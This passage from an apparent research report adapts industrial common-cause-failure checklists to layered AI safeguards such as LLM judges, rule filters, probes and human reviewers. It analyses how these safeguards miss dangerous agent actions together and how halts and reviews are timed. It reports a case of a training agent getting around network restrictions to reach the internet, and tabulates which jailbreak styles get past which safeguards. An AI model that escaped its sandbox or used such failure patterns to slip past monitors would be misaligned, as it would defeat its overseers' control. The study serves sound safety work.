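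People who supervise AI agents can also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Because all the reports involve damage, they cannot be used to estimate how often people approve harmful actions overall.

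*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A developer who relaxes controls because a long run of approvals seems to show that an agent is safe could be relying on reviews that nobody really carried out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately. An attacker could do so by making the classifier raise many harmless flags, which would tire the human reviewers who have to check them.

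One common remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and contrasts a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, whose reviewer approves a malicious action unread. This example is illustrative, and Yan's results do not support the idea that fewer prompts alone improve review. Participants who saw ten actions spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with about 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, but they approved no less overreach. Another group set its own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached it. However, a session of 18 actions is too short to show how people behave after hundreds.

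A developer can test reviewers directly, whatever their workload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. This serves the same purpose as the yearly function test on a shutdown valve. If a team approved ten of 50 planted actions, its estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. Some of the planted actions should carry a wrong "safe" verdict from the classifier, because an overall miss rate does not measure how much reviewers defer to the classifier.

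### Stopping the system in time

The IEC checklist gives credit for a self-test through the factor Z only if the plant reaches a safe state before the next channel fails. Govardhan Rao and colleagues write that a dangerous failure revealed by a test counts as safe only if effective automatic or manual action follows. The same condition makes sense for an AI stack, where noticing that an agent has got past one barrier helps only if the agent stops before it gets past the next one or does harm.

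OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, likewise counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. The 35 seconds cover halting the job, but not noticing a problem or deciding what to do about it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all such requests, as a fail-closed valve shuts when it loses power. The system covers research jobs, and OpenAI handles customer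 services separately, so the 35 seconds can't be taken as a halt time for its public products.

Noticing a problem and deciding to act can take much longer than the halt itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff who could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes were expected to pause the activity. If both stages took the full time, a 35-second halt would account for about 1% of the total. 凤凰网 reports that monitors can now also pause some jobs directly, without waiting for a human decision.

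An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how the stages can differ. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training got around its network restrictions and began questioning a chatbot on the public internet. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first query got through, and a staff member acknowledged it within three more minutes. The automatic stop that should have followed failed, and the manual shutdown came roughly two and a half hours after the alert. If staff had ordered a working 35-second halt when they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the first query, including the 12 minutes before the alert, which no halt mechanism could have shortened.

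An AI counterpart of Z would therefore have to combine detection with timing:

share of breaches stopped = share detected × share of those still harmless when the halt takes effect.

If monitors detect 90% of breaches, but half of the detected ones do their harm within 16 minutes, a halt at 16 minutes stops only 45% of all breaches in time. Eliminating the last 35 seconds would barely change this figure, but an earlier alert might change it a lot.

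The IEC's time limits for tests would not transfer to AI safeguards. A logic unit tested every 12 minutes would get no credit, while sensors tested that often could get full credit. A developer would instead need to estimate how quickly an agent could do harm after its first breach, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

The effectiveness of human review also depends on what the system does when nobody responds to an alert. Suppose that out of 100 real alerts, staff wrongly dismiss five and fail to deal with another ten in time. All 15 jobs continue if the system lets jobs run unless someone stops them, but only the five dismissed jobs continue if it pauses jobs automatically when the deadline passes. Automatic pausing also interrupts harmless work.

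OpenAI's August document gives targets for response times but doesn't report how often staff wrongly dismiss alerts, how many alerts each person receives or how long past responses took. The missing dismissal rate matters most. If monitors raise an alert for 90% of breaches and staff wrongly dismiss 2% of those alerts, they would order a halt in 88% of all breaches. If they dismiss 40%, they would order a halt in 54%, although the halt time would be 35 seconds in both cases.

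## The checklist applied category by category to AI safeguards

A safeguard that looks for harm resembles a sensor more than a logic unit. The table below therefore uses the sensor questions from the IEC's 1997 draft and their points, which total 100. "Fully" means an AI developer could answer almost the same question. "Partly" means the idea carries over, but the developer would have to check something different or a yes would count for less.

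| Category | IEC question, paraphrased | Points | Nearest question for AI safeguards | Translates | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Do the signal cables take separate routes? | 3 | None | Not at all | |
| Separation | Do the channels have separate circuit boards and cabinets? | 7 | Do the safeguards have separate contexts, inputs and model weights? | Partly | Rules and judges |
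| Diversity | Do the sensors use different physical principles? | 7.5 | Do the safeguards detect harm by different mechanisms? | Partly | Rules and judges |
| Diversity | Do they have different electrical designs, for example from different manufacturers? | 5.5 | Do they come from different vendors? | Partly | Rules and judges |
| Diversity | Are there at least three spare channels? | 2.5 | Are there several more safeguards than necessary? | Partly | Four judges together |
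| Diversity | Did separate people test the channels (and, for logic units, design them)? | 2 | Did separate teams build and test the safeguards? | Fully | Separately written programs |
| Diversity | Do different people maintain the channels at different times? | 2.5 | Do different people update the safeguards at different times? | Fully | Offshore transmitters |
| Complexity and experience | Do the channels exchange data only for tests and voting? | 1 | Does each safeguard rule without seeing the others' verdicts? | Partly | Human review |
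| Complexity and experience | Do the techniques and hardware have over five years of successful use? | 5 | How much real traffic has this exact version handled? | Partly | Changes of model version |
| Complexity and experience | Do the components have over-voltage protection and conservative ratings? | 4 | None | Not at all | |
| Assessment | Did engineers look for shared causes, remove them and cover them in design reviews? | 6 | The same | Fully | Alignment techniques |
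| Assessment | Do engineers analyse every field failure and improve the design? | 4 | Do developers analyse the harm that got through and improve the stack? | Fully | Offshore equipment |
| Procedures | After a failure, do staff find the root cause and inspect similar items? | 2 | After a miss, do staff try similar demands on the other safeguards? | Fully | Offshore equipment |
| Procedures | Do staff stagger maintenance and run tests in between? | 3 | Do staff stagger updates and run tests in between? | Fully | Changes of model version |
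| Procedures | Do the rules forbid moving parts that should stay independent? | 1 | Do the rules stop two safeguards from ending up on one model or prompt? | Fully | Fallback between Claude models |
| Procedures | Do repaired boards pass full tests before reinstallation? | 2 | Do changed safeguards pass full tests before release? | Partly | Retrained guards |
| Procedures | Do self-tests locate the faulty module? | 2 | Does the log show which safeguard and version gave each verdict? | Partly | Changes of model version |
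| Competence | Have designers and maintainers learned what causes common-cause failures? | 10 | Have developers and reviewers learned this? | Fully | Human review |
| Environmental control | Do locks or barriers limit access? | 3 | Who can read or change the rules, prompts and thresholds? | Fully | Attackers who know the rules |
| Environmental control | Will temperature, humidity and the like stay within the tested range? | 4 | Does real traffic resemble the test data? | Partly | Cloud-service actions |
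| Environmental control | Do signal and power cables run separately? | 3 | None | Not at all | |
| Environmental testing | Has the system passed tests for heat, vibration and interference? | 20 | Has the stack faced unfamiliar and adversarial inputs? | Partly | Jailbreak safeguards |

Questions worth 33.5 points translate fully to AI safeguards, questions worth 56.5 translate partly, and questions worth 10 have no counterpart. The questions about how people analyse failures and manage changes carry over best, while those about separation, diversity and testing need more work.

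### Separation and diversity

Context is the easiest thing to separate. *Common Cause Failure*, a personal wiki page on AI in nuclear safety, lists separate contexts as an enforceable replacement for physical separation. It lists using different models as only a partial defence, because they may have learned from the same web data.

Developers still have to check that the contexts are separate. When Yang collected verdicts through a coding tool, the tool added the titles of nine project notes to every judge's context. Yang noticed and collected the verdicts again without the titles. On the cloud collection, each judge gave the same result (stopped or not stopped) both times for 97% to 98% of the actions. These titles had little effect, but a false note that someone had already approved an action could mislead every judge at once.

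Shared inputs can also make safeguards fail together. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often revealed the answer. When DeepSeek V4 Flash could read the descriptions, it missed none of the 87 dangerous actions in the cloud collection, down from seven without them. An input with that much influence could also cause shared misses. If the agent under review writes the description, one misleading sentence could deceive every safeguard that reads it.

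A rule filter can have this problem too. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a hand-written checker inherits the faults of any connector it uses to read the agent's records. They cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 82 may have been read incompletely, including 74 where the reading stopped at exactly the reader's size limit. If the connector cuts a document short before passing it to both a filter and a judge, both will miss a harmful instruction after the cut.

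For diversity, the IEC gives sensors 7.5 points for different physical principles and 5.5 for different electrical designs, such as those from different manufacturers. The evidence from AI suggests a much larger gap between these two kinds of diversity. Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, whereas judges from different vendors shared about as many misses as judges from the same vendor.

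A safeguard that uses a different mechanism from the others may still detect the wrong thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how well their early-layer probe could tell two groups of prompts apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 for harmful and harmless requests, but 0.87 for two collections that were both harmless, so it was largely detecting topics. An assessor who knew only that the probe read the model's internal activity would give it points for diversity, even though that diversity provides little protection.

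The question about spare channels also gives too many points. Four judges, any of which can block an action, would earn all 2.5 points, although Yang found them equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers. Answering yes to the question about separate designers should earn few points too, since separately written programs still failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### Experience, analysis and changes

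Five years of field experience is an unrealistic requirement for a language-model judge, since vendors replace models much faster than that. Even experience with one version may not carry over to a new setting. The operator's records list Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge in two of Yang's collections, but it missed 48 dangerous actions in one and 72 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on six of 379 harmless actions in one and 76 in the other. The two collections differed in their instructions, batch sizes and file handling. A useful checklist question for AI would therefore be how much traffic a version has handled with the same prompt and case format.

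The assessment category needs the least adaptation. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways each part of a system can fail, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts this method to AI. For each failure, developers record the causes, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. The causes include changes to an outside tool's interface, unclear escalation paths and weak change control. To capture dependence, a developer could add a column for the other safeguards that the same cause would affect. Dung and Mai's table of failure modes is a rough version of this for alignment techniques.

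Staggered updates translate well in principle. If a developer moves two judges to a new model on the same day, both are exposed to any new weakness at once. Updating one first leaves time to test it while the other still runs the old model. With a hosted model, however, the vendor may choose the update date. Yang requested DeepSeek under the general name "deepseek-chat", and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered all 1,638 calls. A developer who configures only a general name cannot guarantee that updates will be staggered.

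The competence questions apply to AI teams almost word for word, but there is little evidence that the answers predict joint misses. None of the AI experiments varied the staff's training.

Restricting access to AI safeguards reduces the number of people who can weaken several layers by changing a shared setting, and makes the rules harder for attackers to learn. The second benefit may not last, because an attacker can often work out a filter's rules by trying different requests.

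### Operating conditions

Temperature and humidity have no direct counterpart, but the idea of a tested range still applies, so a yes to this question holds only while the traffic stays the same. Yang's rules missed a far larger share of dangerous actions in the cloud collection than in the collections the project used to develop them. False alarm rates can change just as sharply. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their main test set.

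The question on environmental testing, worth 20 points, is the hardest to restate for AI safeguards. Engineers can test equipment to levels of heat and vibration set by recognised standards, but a safeguard's test result depends on the type of attack. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that four of the safeguards around Vicuna blocked.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with a known suffix | Fluent prompts from a search |
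|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The suffix is text that an attacker adds to any request to make the model comply. A developer who tested only that attack would consider the likelihood filter perfect, and one who tested only plain requests would trust the middle-layer probe, but the fluent prompts got past both. Even the guard model did much worse when attackers rewrote the requests.

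An AI version of the question would have to specify the attacker, and it should not award all 20 points for a single yes.

### Questions missing from the IEC list

The IEC list has no adequate questions for several causes of joint misses. The table gives six proposed additions and the evidence an assessor could request for each.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do the safeguards, or the model they protect, share a base model or training data? | Model versions and data sources for every layer; joint misses after replacing one base model |
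| Have they learned the same misleading cue? | Joint misses on several wordings of the same requests |
| Do they follow the same policy text or learn from the same labels? | Authorship of policies, prompts and labels; test cases from people who have not read them |
| Does one layer see another's verdict? | Results with the verdict hidden, shown correctly and deliberately reversed |
| Can a model version change without notice? | The model named in the log for every call; fallback rules; tests of the replacement |
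| Can an attacker adapt to the whole stack? | Attacks on the assembled stack with stated knowledge and a stated number of attempts |

A shared base model can affect more than two neighbouring layers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a software pipeline in which one model writes the code, reviews it and designs the tests. The model may introduce a flaw, overlook it in review and never write a test for it.

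How many points to deduct for a shared base model is unknown. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest testing whether the shared model causes the dependence that remains after controlling for difficulty. If it does, strengthening the model's safety training should reduce that dependence. In their data, the average correlation after controlling for difficulty was 0.171 around Vicuna and 0.187 around the more cautious Llama-2. There is no sign of a reduction, but the two models differ in other ways and the estimates are rough.

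To check for a shared cue, such as the blunt wording that Karne found several monitors relied on, an assessor needs to test the actual verdicts. Some guards also label whether an answer is a refusal, but monitoring that label would miss many wrong verdicts. Feng and colleagues found that when an added refusal sentence changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless, the refusal label changed too in only 18.6% to 65.5% of cases, depending on the guard.

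Safeguards that share no technology can still fail together if they rely on the same policy text. If the policy omits a dangerous action, the person who writes the rules and the person who writes the judge's prompt may both leave it out. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a software inventory would not list this shared cause. The extended checklist by Govardhan Rao and colleagues comes close to covering it with a question about whether different design groups worked from separate requirements. An AI developer can hardly run two conflicting policies, but can ask someone who has not read the policy to write test cases from its purpose.

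The IEC checklist's question about connections between channels is worth only one point and allows the channels to exchange data for voting. Visible suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, so a question about such suggestions should be worth more than 1% of the score.

For version changes, the log must cover more than the model's name. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a software package can silently load only some of its rules, so they would record the rules and guardrails in force when the system runs.

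*SAGE* shows how a developer might describe an attacker. Its attacker can vary prompts and sessions but has a limited number of queries and cannot change the code. The analysis excludes stolen model weights, tampering during training and manipulation of staff. A developer who states these exclusions also tells the assessor which attacks the claim of independence doesn't cover.

### Two pairs scored with the IEC points

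Two pairs from Yang's test show what the original points would give. One combines Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5, a judge from another vendor. The other combines Opus with the rule filter. The scoring rests on these assumptions:

- Each safeguard has its own context and runs on separate computers, so both pairs earn the 7 points for boards and cabinets.
- A different vendor counts as a different manufacturer, and the rule filter also counts as a different sensing principle.
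- Separate people test and update the safeguards, at different times, and no safeguard sees another's verdict.
- The developer follows every practice in the assessment, procedures and competence categories and limits access.
- Neither pair has five years of field experience. Neither can guarantee that traffic will stay within the tested range, because attackers choose some of it.
- With only two safeguards, neither pair earns points for spare channels.
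- Both pairs pass a full set of adversarial tests, which earns the 20 points for environmental testing.
- Questions with no counterpart earn nothing, and neither pair gets credit for self-tests, because a safeguard gives no signal when it misses something.

These are assumptions about a well-run deployment and do not describe Yang's test setup.

| Category | Opus and GPT-5.5 | Opus and rules |
|---|---|---|
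| Separation | 7 | 7 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 10 | 17.5 |
| Complexity and experience | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 10 | 10 |
| Procedures | 10 | 10 |
| Competence | 10 | 10 |
| Environmental control | 3 | 3 |
| Environmental testing | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 78.5 |
| β from the IEC table | 2% | 2% |
| β from Yang's counts | 43% | about 0 |

The checklist gives both pairs the same β, although one has strong dependence and the other has none that Yang could detect. In both totals, complexity and environmental control also each contribute less than 5% of the score, the minimum the IEC advises for every category.

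Under other assumptions, β differs between the pairs only when a boundary in the IEC table falls between their scores. If the questions with no counterpart earned full marks, the totals would be 81 and 88.5, and β would still be 2% for both pairs. Without the adversarial tests, the totals would be 51 and 58.5, and β would be 5% for both. If the people who maintain the safeguards had no training in common-cause failures, however, the totals would be 66 and 73.5, and β would be 5% for the two judges and 2% for the judge and the rules.

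No set of answers could reproduce the result for the two judges, because the table never gives more than 10% for sensors, or 5% for logic units. The shortfall is clear from the number of the 560 dangerous actions that both safeguards miss, with referrals to human review counted as misses:

| Pair | Predicted with β = 2% | Predicted with β = 10% | Counted by Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and GPT-5.5 | 7 | 11 | 27 |
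| Opus and rules | 10 | 14 | 7 |

With β at 2%, the checklist predicts fewer joint misses for the two judges than for the judge and the rules, because GPT-5.5 misses less on its own. In the actual counts, the two judges have more. Chance does not explain the shortfall for the judges either, since Yang's 95% interval for their joint misses corresponds to a β of about 25% to 65%. Neither do GPT-5.5's poorly documented verdicts, since Opus and DeepSeek, whose verdicts have full records, are also equivalent to 1.34 layers.

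The IEC may never have meant β to include misses caused by difficult demands. Yang's highest estimate is that difficulty accounts for about 62% of the judges' excess joint misses. Removing that share from this pair would still leave a β of about 17%.

Wider bands or new points could raise the maximum, but they would not be enough, because the two pairs get almost the same answers to the existing questions. Only the 7.5 points for a different sensing principle separate them. The proposed questions about base models and learned cues would separate them more clearly, since the rule filter has neither. But this is weak support for the new questions, because anyone writing them now already knows how these pairs performed.

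### How well β fits an AI stack

Some AI failures fit the original model. If two judges run in one data centre, a power cut disables both until someone restores the power. A β for such outages has its usual meaning, and the IEC's questions about cables and cabinets are relevant again.

Misses are different because the safeguard is working as designed but gives the wrong answer for a particular input. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same distinction for cars. It concludes that technical measures can often deal with the shared causes of hardware and software faults, but that when a working sensor performs too poorly, using different types of sensor can reduce the influence of shared factors but not remove it. The framework represents those factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each factor its own probabilities, instead of combining them in one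 number.

The checklist is also hard to apply to pairs of safeguards that differ in kind. The IEC method scores sensors, logic units and actuators separately, so it never assigns one β to a pair as different as a pressure sensor and a valve. An AI stack relies on such pairs, for example a classifier and a human reviewer. For these pairs, as for the guard model and the likelihood filter, β depends on which safeguard is the baseline.

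A conditional miss rate avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 missed 27 of the 61 dangerous actions that Opus missed, or 44%, while the rules missed seven of them, or 11%. A developer whose only judge is Opus can use these figures to see what each addition would leave uncaught. The figures do not separate common causes from coincidence, but the developer can choose between GPT-5.5 and the rules without knowing which is responsible.

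A single β works even less well for a larger stack, because using one means assuming that a common cause disables every safeguard. Yang's six pairs of judges have an average β of 0.48, which predicts about 35 joint misses for all four judges, but Yang counted 19. For the rules and the four judges together, the average over all ten pairs is 0.30, which predicts about 22 joint misses, but Yang counted two.

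Using a separate β for each pair would preserve more detail, but five safeguards have ten pairs, so three types of attacker would require 30 values. Even those would not determine how often all five safeguards fail together. It would be simpler to measure the whole stack against each type of attacker and use pairwise β values to choose which safeguards to include.

The values also depend on the model the safeguards protect. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the perturbation aggregator on prompts that their search had produced against each bare model. On Vicuna, it reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 54%. On Llama-2, the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. They conclude that a measure of diversity applies only to a particular combination of stack, attacker and protected model. They also recommend treating an estimate from a weak attacker as an upper limit on diversity, since a stronger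 attacker may find weaknesses the safeguards share.

Adding up points can also hide a serious weakness in one category behind strengths in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade AI audits on who controls the auditor, what components it shares with the agent and how trustworthy the evidence is. They compared ways of combining these three grades for all 64 possible sets of grades. Averaging gave an audit more credit than their model justified in 92.2% of cases, and using the lowest grade did so in 26.6%. These figures depend on parameters they chose, but adding up IEC points can also give too much credit. Ten points for training staff could offset the loss of every point for separation, even if one model served as both the agent and its judge.

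Ghanem and Al-Bander's model treats each shared component as a separate cause and combines their failure rates. If a shared base model makes both safeguards miss 4% of demands, and a shared policy independently makes them miss 2%, the total is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 5.9%. This fits the idea of a common cause better than points do. However, they acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the rate for each component, and the formula overstates the total if two components fail through the same mechanism.

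### The list as an unscored design review

A developer could use the checklist's questions without converting the answers to β. Engineers already use common-cause checklists both with and without that conversion. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard that requires redundant equipment to score at least 65 points on such a checklist. The score determines only whether the equipment passes. The study assigns the equipment a β of 10% in a separate calculation under another standard.

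In the *Safety Analysis Checklist* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, reviewers give yes-or-no answers with reasons instead of points. They have to say whether the team has identified possible dependent failures, whether the countermeasures work and whether the analysis has led to new tests. The last question suits AI safeguards particularly well, because developers can easily run many tests once they know which shared weakness to look for.

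Such a review could have found problems before anyone calculated a correlation, including one CivicShield layer reusing another's scores and Opus 4.8 possibly replacing Opus 5. In both cases, asking how the parts connect would reveal the problem and suggest a remedy.

The main argument against an unscored list is that it cannot support a claim about how often harm gets through. A developer could answer yes to every question and still have two judges that miss the same actions. Reviewers may also treat the answers as paperwork, especially if answering no has no consequences. Without points, the list does not help a team decide whether to spend its budget on a second vendor or on better failure analysis.

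These objections apply less to a list that requires a test result for each important answer. The answer "We use a different vendor" would then be incomplete until the developer had counted the joint misses. The scored version has the same weaknesses, since its β does not reflect measured dependence. It also adds a precise-looking number that could mislead people.

The humanoid-robot study also suggests assigning a cautious value to pairs that nobody has tested, regardless of the checklist. For AI judges, 10% would be too low. *Common Cause Failure* takes the strictest position. It treats a group of AI agents as a single adviser and gives no credit for redundancy among them, on the grounds that engineers have no failure history from which to estimate how often language models make the same errors. Kohli and Yang have since shown that researchers can measure this for particular models and tasks.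 Where no such measurement exists, a developer could assume that a second judge adds nothing, then claim only the improvement that joint tests demonstrate.

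## The evidence needed to calibrate an AI checklist

To determine how many points a checklist should give for a separate base model or a staggered update, researchers would need joint tests of many stacks and checklist answers for each. Testing one stack shows only how often that stack fails. SINTEF had to rely on recorded offshore failures, but AI researchers can produce much of the data by experiment.

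### A calibration study, step by step

1. Define a demand and a miss. For an agent, a demand could be one action or a whole task. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards should count as missing any demand whose harm is already done. Referrals to a person can count as catches or misses, so the study should report both, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* does. The test material must not give away the answer. The descriptions that Yang hid from the judges contained a giveaway word for 126 of the 560 dangerous actions.
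2. Fix the attacker, the thresholds and the model versions. The researchers state what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed, and they use more than one type of attack. They set every threshold on harmless text that serves no other purpose. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used 805 general instructions for this. The log records which model gave each verdict.
3. Score the stacks. At least two raters answer the checklist separately for each stack, using its documents, settings and staff interviews. They finish before anyone measures a joint miss, so the results cannot influence their answers.
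4. Measure joint misses on shared inputs. Every layer rules on every demand, even if an earlier layer has already blocked it.
5. Attack the assembled stack. Same-prompt failures do not determine whole-stack success, so the study needs both.
6. Fit the weights to the joint misses from step 4, then use them to predict the results for stacks that played no part in the fitting.

The researchers should also publish their analysis rules in advance and report every departure from them. Yang had to abandon one such rule when a model version Yang had not requested answered some of the calls. Yang also withdrew seven candidate conclusions during the analysis.

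### How many demands

The expected number of joint misses is the number of demands multiplied by the joint miss rate. At a joint miss rate of 0.5%, it takes about 2,000 demands to observe ten joint misses. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of demands have a joint miss rate of 0.01%, so it takes about 100,000 demands to observe ten.

If no joint miss occurs, the test still gives an upper limit on the joint miss rate. If the true rate is q, the probability of seeing no joint misses in n demands is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn). This probability falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence limit on q is about 3/n.

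| Joint miss rate | Demands for ten expected joint misses | Demands without a joint miss needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 30,000 |

Ten joint misses are enough to show that a problem exists but not to choose a value of β. Ten joint misses in 2,000 demands give a 95% interval of 0.24% to 0.92% for the joint miss rate. If each of the two safeguards misses 5%, the central estimate of 0.5% corresponds to a β of about 5.5%, but the interval is consistent with any β from zero to about 15%, which covers every value in the IEC table. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a β of 5% when the true value is 10%, researchers would need about 8,000 demands, even if they already knew each safeguard's miss rate exactly.

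Finding no joint misses can be equally uninformative. If two safeguards each miss 1% and never miss together in 2,000 demands, β could still be as high as 14%. Yang therefore reports only a lower limit on the number of equivalent layers when a stack has no joint misses. Yang reports only lower limits for the pairs combining rules with a judge on the collection used to tune the rules.

These figures assume that the demands are unrelated. Researchers can cheaply turn 200 harmful requests into 2,000 by rewording each one ten times, but a safeguard that misses one version will often miss the others. With m versions of each request and a correlation of r between their outcomes, the equivalent number of unrelated demands is

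n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 demands are worth only about 364.

Testing mainly on difficult demands would produce joint misses faster, but it can distort β. In the earlier example, only the difficult half of demands could get past a safeguard. Two safeguards would look independent if tested on that half alone, but β is about 0.12 across all demands. Researchers who oversample difficult demands therefore need to know how common those demands are in the traffic of interest and weight the results accordingly.

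### How many stacks

Seven safeguards form 21 pairs, but those pairs provide less evidence for fitting eight category weights than 21 independent results would. Each safeguard belongs to six pairs, so one unusually weak safeguard affects six results. The pairs also share the same protected model, demands and grader. In the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, four of the seven safeguards made almost no difference to the model's responses, so the six pairs among them mostly compare the bare model with itself.

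A more basic problem is that most checklist answers do not vary within a stack. If one company trains all the staff, analyses all the failures and controls all the access, every pair of safeguards gets the same marks for those categories, so comparing the pairs cannot reveal how much weight those categories should have. Pairs from one stack can help estimate only the weights for separation, diversity and perhaps complexity.

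The study therefore needs many stacks from many developers. With nine stacks, a formula with eight weights and a baseline could match the results exactly, whatever they were. A common rule of thumb in regression is at least ten observations per weight, or about 80 stacks here. Several versions of one company's stack would not count as separate observations for categories such as competence.

Experiments can reduce that number for technical questions. Researchers could build stacks that differ in four respects, such as whether the layers share a base model, a policy text, an input source and a vendor. Covering every combination takes 16 stacks, and each feature's effect is estimated by comparing the average for the eight stacks that share it with the average for the eight that don't. Karne's retraining of a guard was a small experiment of this type. Building 16 versions of a physical plant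 would be impractical. Training and procedures are harder to vary, so their weights would probably have to come from comparisons between companies or from judgment.

When the researchers test the weights, they should hold back all the stacks from some companies rather than a random selection of stacks. Otherwise the formula could appear to predict well because it was fitted to other stacks from the same company. They should also compare its predictions with those of two simpler methods: giving every stack the average β, and using only whether both layers are language-model judges. If the full checklist predicts joint misses no better than the second method, its other items have not been shown to improve the prediction.

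### Wrong labels and unreliable graders

Small labelling errors can make β appear large. Suppose 10,000 test demands are labelled harmful, but 100 are actually harmless. Two independent safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful demands will have about one true joint miss. Both will also correctly let the 100 harmless demands through, but these will count as joint misses, giving an apparent β of about 50%.

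For the cloud collection in Yang's study, an independent annotator relabelled 224 actions without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 193 actions (86%), and the other 31 were discarded. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82. Discarding disputed actions removes many wrong labels, but it may also remove ambiguous actions that several safeguards would miss together. Reporting results with and without the disputed actions would show how much discarding them changes the results.

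Wrong labels could also have favoured the rules in the other two collections, because one project supplied the actions and adjusted the rules to them. If that project labelled a harmless action as dangerous, the rules would probably block it while two sensible judges allowed it. Both judges would then appear to have missed a dangerous action that the rules caught. The cloud collection is less exposed to this problem because the rules were not written for it. Pairs that included the rules also counted as more layers than pairs of judges in that collection, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

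Studies of jailbreaks also need a grader to decide whether an answer is harmful. Random grading errors make safeguards look less dependent. Suppose two safeguards fail on the same 10% of demands, so φ is 1. If the grader independently gets 5% of the results wrong for each safeguard, the measured φ is only about 0.6. But if both safeguards let the same answer through and the grader marks it once, any mistake affects both results and can make the safeguards look more dependent.

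Repeated runs help to estimate the random variation in results. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the average φ for the fifteen pairs was 0.585, and φ for repeated attacks on the bare model was 0.62. Dividing the first by the second, a standard correction for unreliable measurement, gives 0.94. This correction assumes that attacks on the safeguards were as repeatable as those on the bare model, but it shows how much noise can lower the measured dependence.

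People should check every apparent joint miss and a random sample of the other results. If they checked only the joint misses, they would remove the false ones without finding any that the grader had overlooked, and the final β would be too low.

### How closely raters must agree

For sensors without credit for self-tests, the IEC table changes β at 45 and 70 points. A stack with 57.5 points, midway between the two, can gain or lose 12 points without changing β. Opus and GPT-5.5 scored 71, so a rater who withheld the 2 points for separate testing teams would give them 69 and raise β from 2% to 5%.

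If each rater's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, two raters will put a stack with a true score of 71 in different bands about half the time. They will almost never disagree about the band of a stack with a true score of 85. A disagreement about adversarial testing is more serious because that question is worth 20 points, enough to change the band of any stack that scores between 70 and 90 with those points included.

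A scale without bands avoids sudden jumps, but every disagreement over a score changes the result. On Humphreys' scale, choosing b instead of a for procedures lowers β by (3,000 − 720) / 50,000, or 4.6 percentage points.

Agreement should be measured separately for each question, using κ, because a high raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two raters agree on 85 of 100 answers and each says yes 80% of the time. Chance would produce 68% agreement, so κ is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. The cloud labels had almost the same raw agreement but a much higher κ of 0.82. A pilot with about ten stacks could identify questions that need clearer wording before the main study.

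Disagreement between raters also weakens the fitted weights. With a single category, if random rater error causes half the variation in scores, the fitted weight will be about half its true size. Averaging two raters' scores would raise it to about two-thirds of its true size. A category might therefore appear unimportant because raters cannot score it consistently.

### What production records could add

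Test demands may differ from real ones, so researchers would also want every layer's verdict on real traffic. The main obstacle is that most stacks stop a request as soon as one layer blocks it, so the later layers never evaluate it.

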